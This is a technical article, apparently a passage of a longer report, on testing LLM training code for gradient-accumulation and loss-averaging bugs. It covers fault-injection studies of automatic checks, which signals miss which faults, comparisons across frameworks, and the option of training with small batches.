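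Rounding will cause small differences even in a correct trainer. The tester can measure them by repeating the procedure with eight texts that have equal numbers of targets. The mean of means is correct for such texts, so any remaining difference comes from rounding, provided that the trainer has no other fault. A difference many times larger on the unequal texts indicates a real error. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits and could hide a small error.

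A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and training often adds a loss that encourages the model to use them evenly. For some of these models, that loss depends on which texts share a micro-batch, so a correct trainer would fail the test unless the tester switched the added loss off.

ebsmothers (2024), in *Normalize CE loss by total number of (non-padding) tokens*, used a version of this test on torchtune, comparing loss curves instead of gradients. The comparison had four runs: the old code and the new code, each with a batch of N examples and with N micro-batches of one. Three curves coincided, and only the old code with accumulation differed. Including the old full-batch run was a good precaution, because it showed that the new code had not made both of its own runs wrong in the same way.

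ebsmothers repeated the comparison on two GPUs, with the same result. But all four of those runs used two GPUs, so the test could not reveal an error in how the devices combined their gradients. A thorough test has to vary the number of devices as well as the number of micro-batches.

Saving the wrong copy of the gradient can also hide a fault. With DeepSpeed's CPU-offloading bug, the GPU held the correct total while the optimizer used only the first micro-batch's gradient. Where the software allows it, a tester can avoid this problem by making one update with plain gradient descent and comparing the weights before and after, because each weight changes by the learning rate times the gradient the optimizer used.

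### Checks that researchers tested with known faults

In 2026, researchers tested how well automatic checks detect training errors by deliberately introducing faults. The most relevant work is *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Amazon system in which an AI agent changes a training program's settings to make it run faster. Some faster settings alter what the model learns, so each proposed change must pass two checks. The first compares the new settings with a list of changes known to be harmful. The second rejects a run if its loss at the first step, before any update, differs from the original program's by more than 5%.

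Fan and colleagues tried the checks on runs whose correct verdict they already knew:

| Runs | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Legitimate changes and repeated runs | 460 of 460 |
| Faulty settings | 29 of 29 |
| Code faults that change the model's predictions or their labels | 5 of 5 |
| Code faults that mainly affect the update | 0 of 9 |

The perfect score on faulty settings is less impressive than it looks, because the first check can only detect faults on its list. Nineteen of the 29 faulty settings had the same defect, which the developers added to the list after the agent had proposed it.

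One of the faulty settings closely resembles the 2024 bug. Fan and colleagues switched off the option that averages the loss over tokens, and the first-step loss rose by 0.5%. Legitimate changes moved it by up to 2%, so no threshold on the loss could have caught this fault without also rejecting correct runs. The system refused the change only because the setting was on the list. If a programmer had made the same mistake in the code, both checks would probably have missed it.

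The loss check worked well for cruder mistakes. Shifting the labels by one token, as the double shift in Mueller's printed code does, raised the first-step loss by at least 190%. In five of the nine missed faults, devices skipped part of the gradient exchange, which left the first-step loss unchanged.

Two other projects simulated faulty hardware. *TrainSDC (2026)* corrupted values inside the model during the forward and backward passes. The faults with the largest immediate effect on the loss were not always the most harmful, since some faded while others caused lasting damage. *LLM-PRISM (2026)* reports thousands of training runs on small models with simulated GPU defects. When the models used the 16-bit format FP16, a check for invalid loss values turned many crashes into temporary spikes, but some runs still degraded severely without warning. Hardware faults behave differently from a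 consistent error in a formula, but these results are another reason not to judge a fault by its immediate effect on the loss.

### What each signal can miss

People usually judge a training run by its loss, its gradient norm and the finished model's test scores. The table shows how three kinds of fault affect each of these.

| Signal | Mean of means | Gradient K times too large or small | Optimizer uses only the first micro-batch |
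|---|---|---|---|
| First-step loss | May hardly change | Changes only if the displayed loss has the same factor | Unchanged |
| Loss curve | More fluctuation, perhaps the same average | Little change with AdamW, unless the display has the factor | Different average |
| Gradient norm | May not change | Changes by the factor K | Too low |
| Benchmark scores | Any effect may be lost in random variation | Usually little change with AdamW | Clear drop |

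The loss-curve and gradient-norm entries for the first and last faults come from experiments by Limozin and colleagues. Fixing only the optimizer corrected the average loss but left the curve fluctuating, so someone who made that fix and saw an improvement could easily have stopped looking for the other fault.

Comparing gradient norms is useful only if the runs are otherwise identical. It exposed the label-smoothing fault because the two runs differed only in how they split the batch. Across 765 legitimate runs, Fan and colleagues found that harmless changes, such as arranging the model differently across GPUs, altered the first-step norm by −68% to +907%.

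Loss curves also cause false alarms. When Fan and colleagues compared repeated runs of one unchanged program, a standard check on the curves rejected 151 of 702 pairs. In some repeated runs, the losses differed by up to 16.5% within the first few steps.

Gradient accumulation does not affect how evaluation loss is calculated, but batching in the Trainer can. The forum thread *[Trainer] Evaluation loss changes with batch size* describes a loss that changed with the number of examples evaluated at once, probably because the Trainer averages the loss within each batch and then averages those results. Anyone comparing two models by evaluation loss should use the same evaluation batches for both, or add up the token losses and divide once by the total number of tokens.

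### Comparing independent frameworks

Comparing different splits of a batch within one trainer cannot reveal a mistake that affects every split equally, such as a wrong divisor. The reference gradient in the test catches errors in the loss, but a short test may not exercise the optimizer, data loading and communication between GPUs as a full run does. Training the same model in a second framework checks these too. Limozin and colleagues checked their repaired version of OpenRLHF against verl, and the losses and gradient norms agreed. They used a single machine because the number of machines affects the reported gradient norm.

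The second framework has to be independent of the first in the part being checked. TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory could all use DeepSpeed, so a fault in its optimizer could give all three the same wrong result. verl did not depend on DeepSpeed, but its early versions also had the mean of means. Comparing verl with OpenRLHF before November 2025 could therefore have exposed the optimizer bug while making the token weights look correct.

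### Using small batches instead

Someone training on a single GPU can avoid the problem by not accumulating gradients. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) recommends this and using the smallest batch that keeps the GPU working at full speed. The exception is training with copies of the model on several devices, when exchanging gradients after every small batch would take too long.

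Earlier experiments had found small batches unstable or less effective. The paper attributes this largely to an Adam setting called β₂, which determines how quickly Adam forgets past squared gradients. With batches of 1 instead of 16, the optimizer makes 16 times as many updates on the same data, so an unchanged β₂ makes it forget 16 times too fast. The paper's rule corrects for this:

new β₂ = old β₂^(new batch size / old batch size)

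A value of 0.95 for batches of 16 thus becomes 0.95^(1/16), or 0.997, for batches of 1. The learning rate needs less adjustment than a common square-root rule predicts. Going from a batch of 1 to a batch of 1,024 called for a rate about 3 times higher, while the rule predicts 32 times.

The main experiment trained a model with 30 million weights at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, searching for the best settings at each size. All four optimizers tested did best with the smallest batches. With 1.3 billion weights, Adam with a batch of 1 beat a standard AdamW run with a batch of 512, but the standard run used published settings not tuned for this comparison. When the researchers tuned the learning rates for a model with 124 million weights, the two batch sizes performed equally well. The experiments give stronger evidence that small batches do no harm than that they produce better models.

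Most of these experiments were pretraining runs. To test fine-tuning, the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on mathematics problems for five epochs, trying eight learning rates with each method. Adam also worked with a batch size of 1, so they didn't need to store accumulated gradients. Replacing Adam with Adafactor, an optimizer that stores much less, gave the best balance of performance and memory. This is limited evidence about fine-tuning in general, because they tested only one model on one dataset.

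Very small batches can also be slow. The paper estimates that a GPU needs at least several hundred tokens per batch, and sometimes a few thousand, to work efficiently, so a single short chat reply would leave much of its capacity idle.

Small batches don't give every token equal weight either. With one text per update, every text has the same total weight in the loss unless the developer divides every loss by the same fixed number. The faulty trainers also weight texts equally when they use micro-batches of one. Song and colleagues point out that the relative sizes of AdamW's updates may differ from the weights in the loss, because the updates also depend on earlier gradients.
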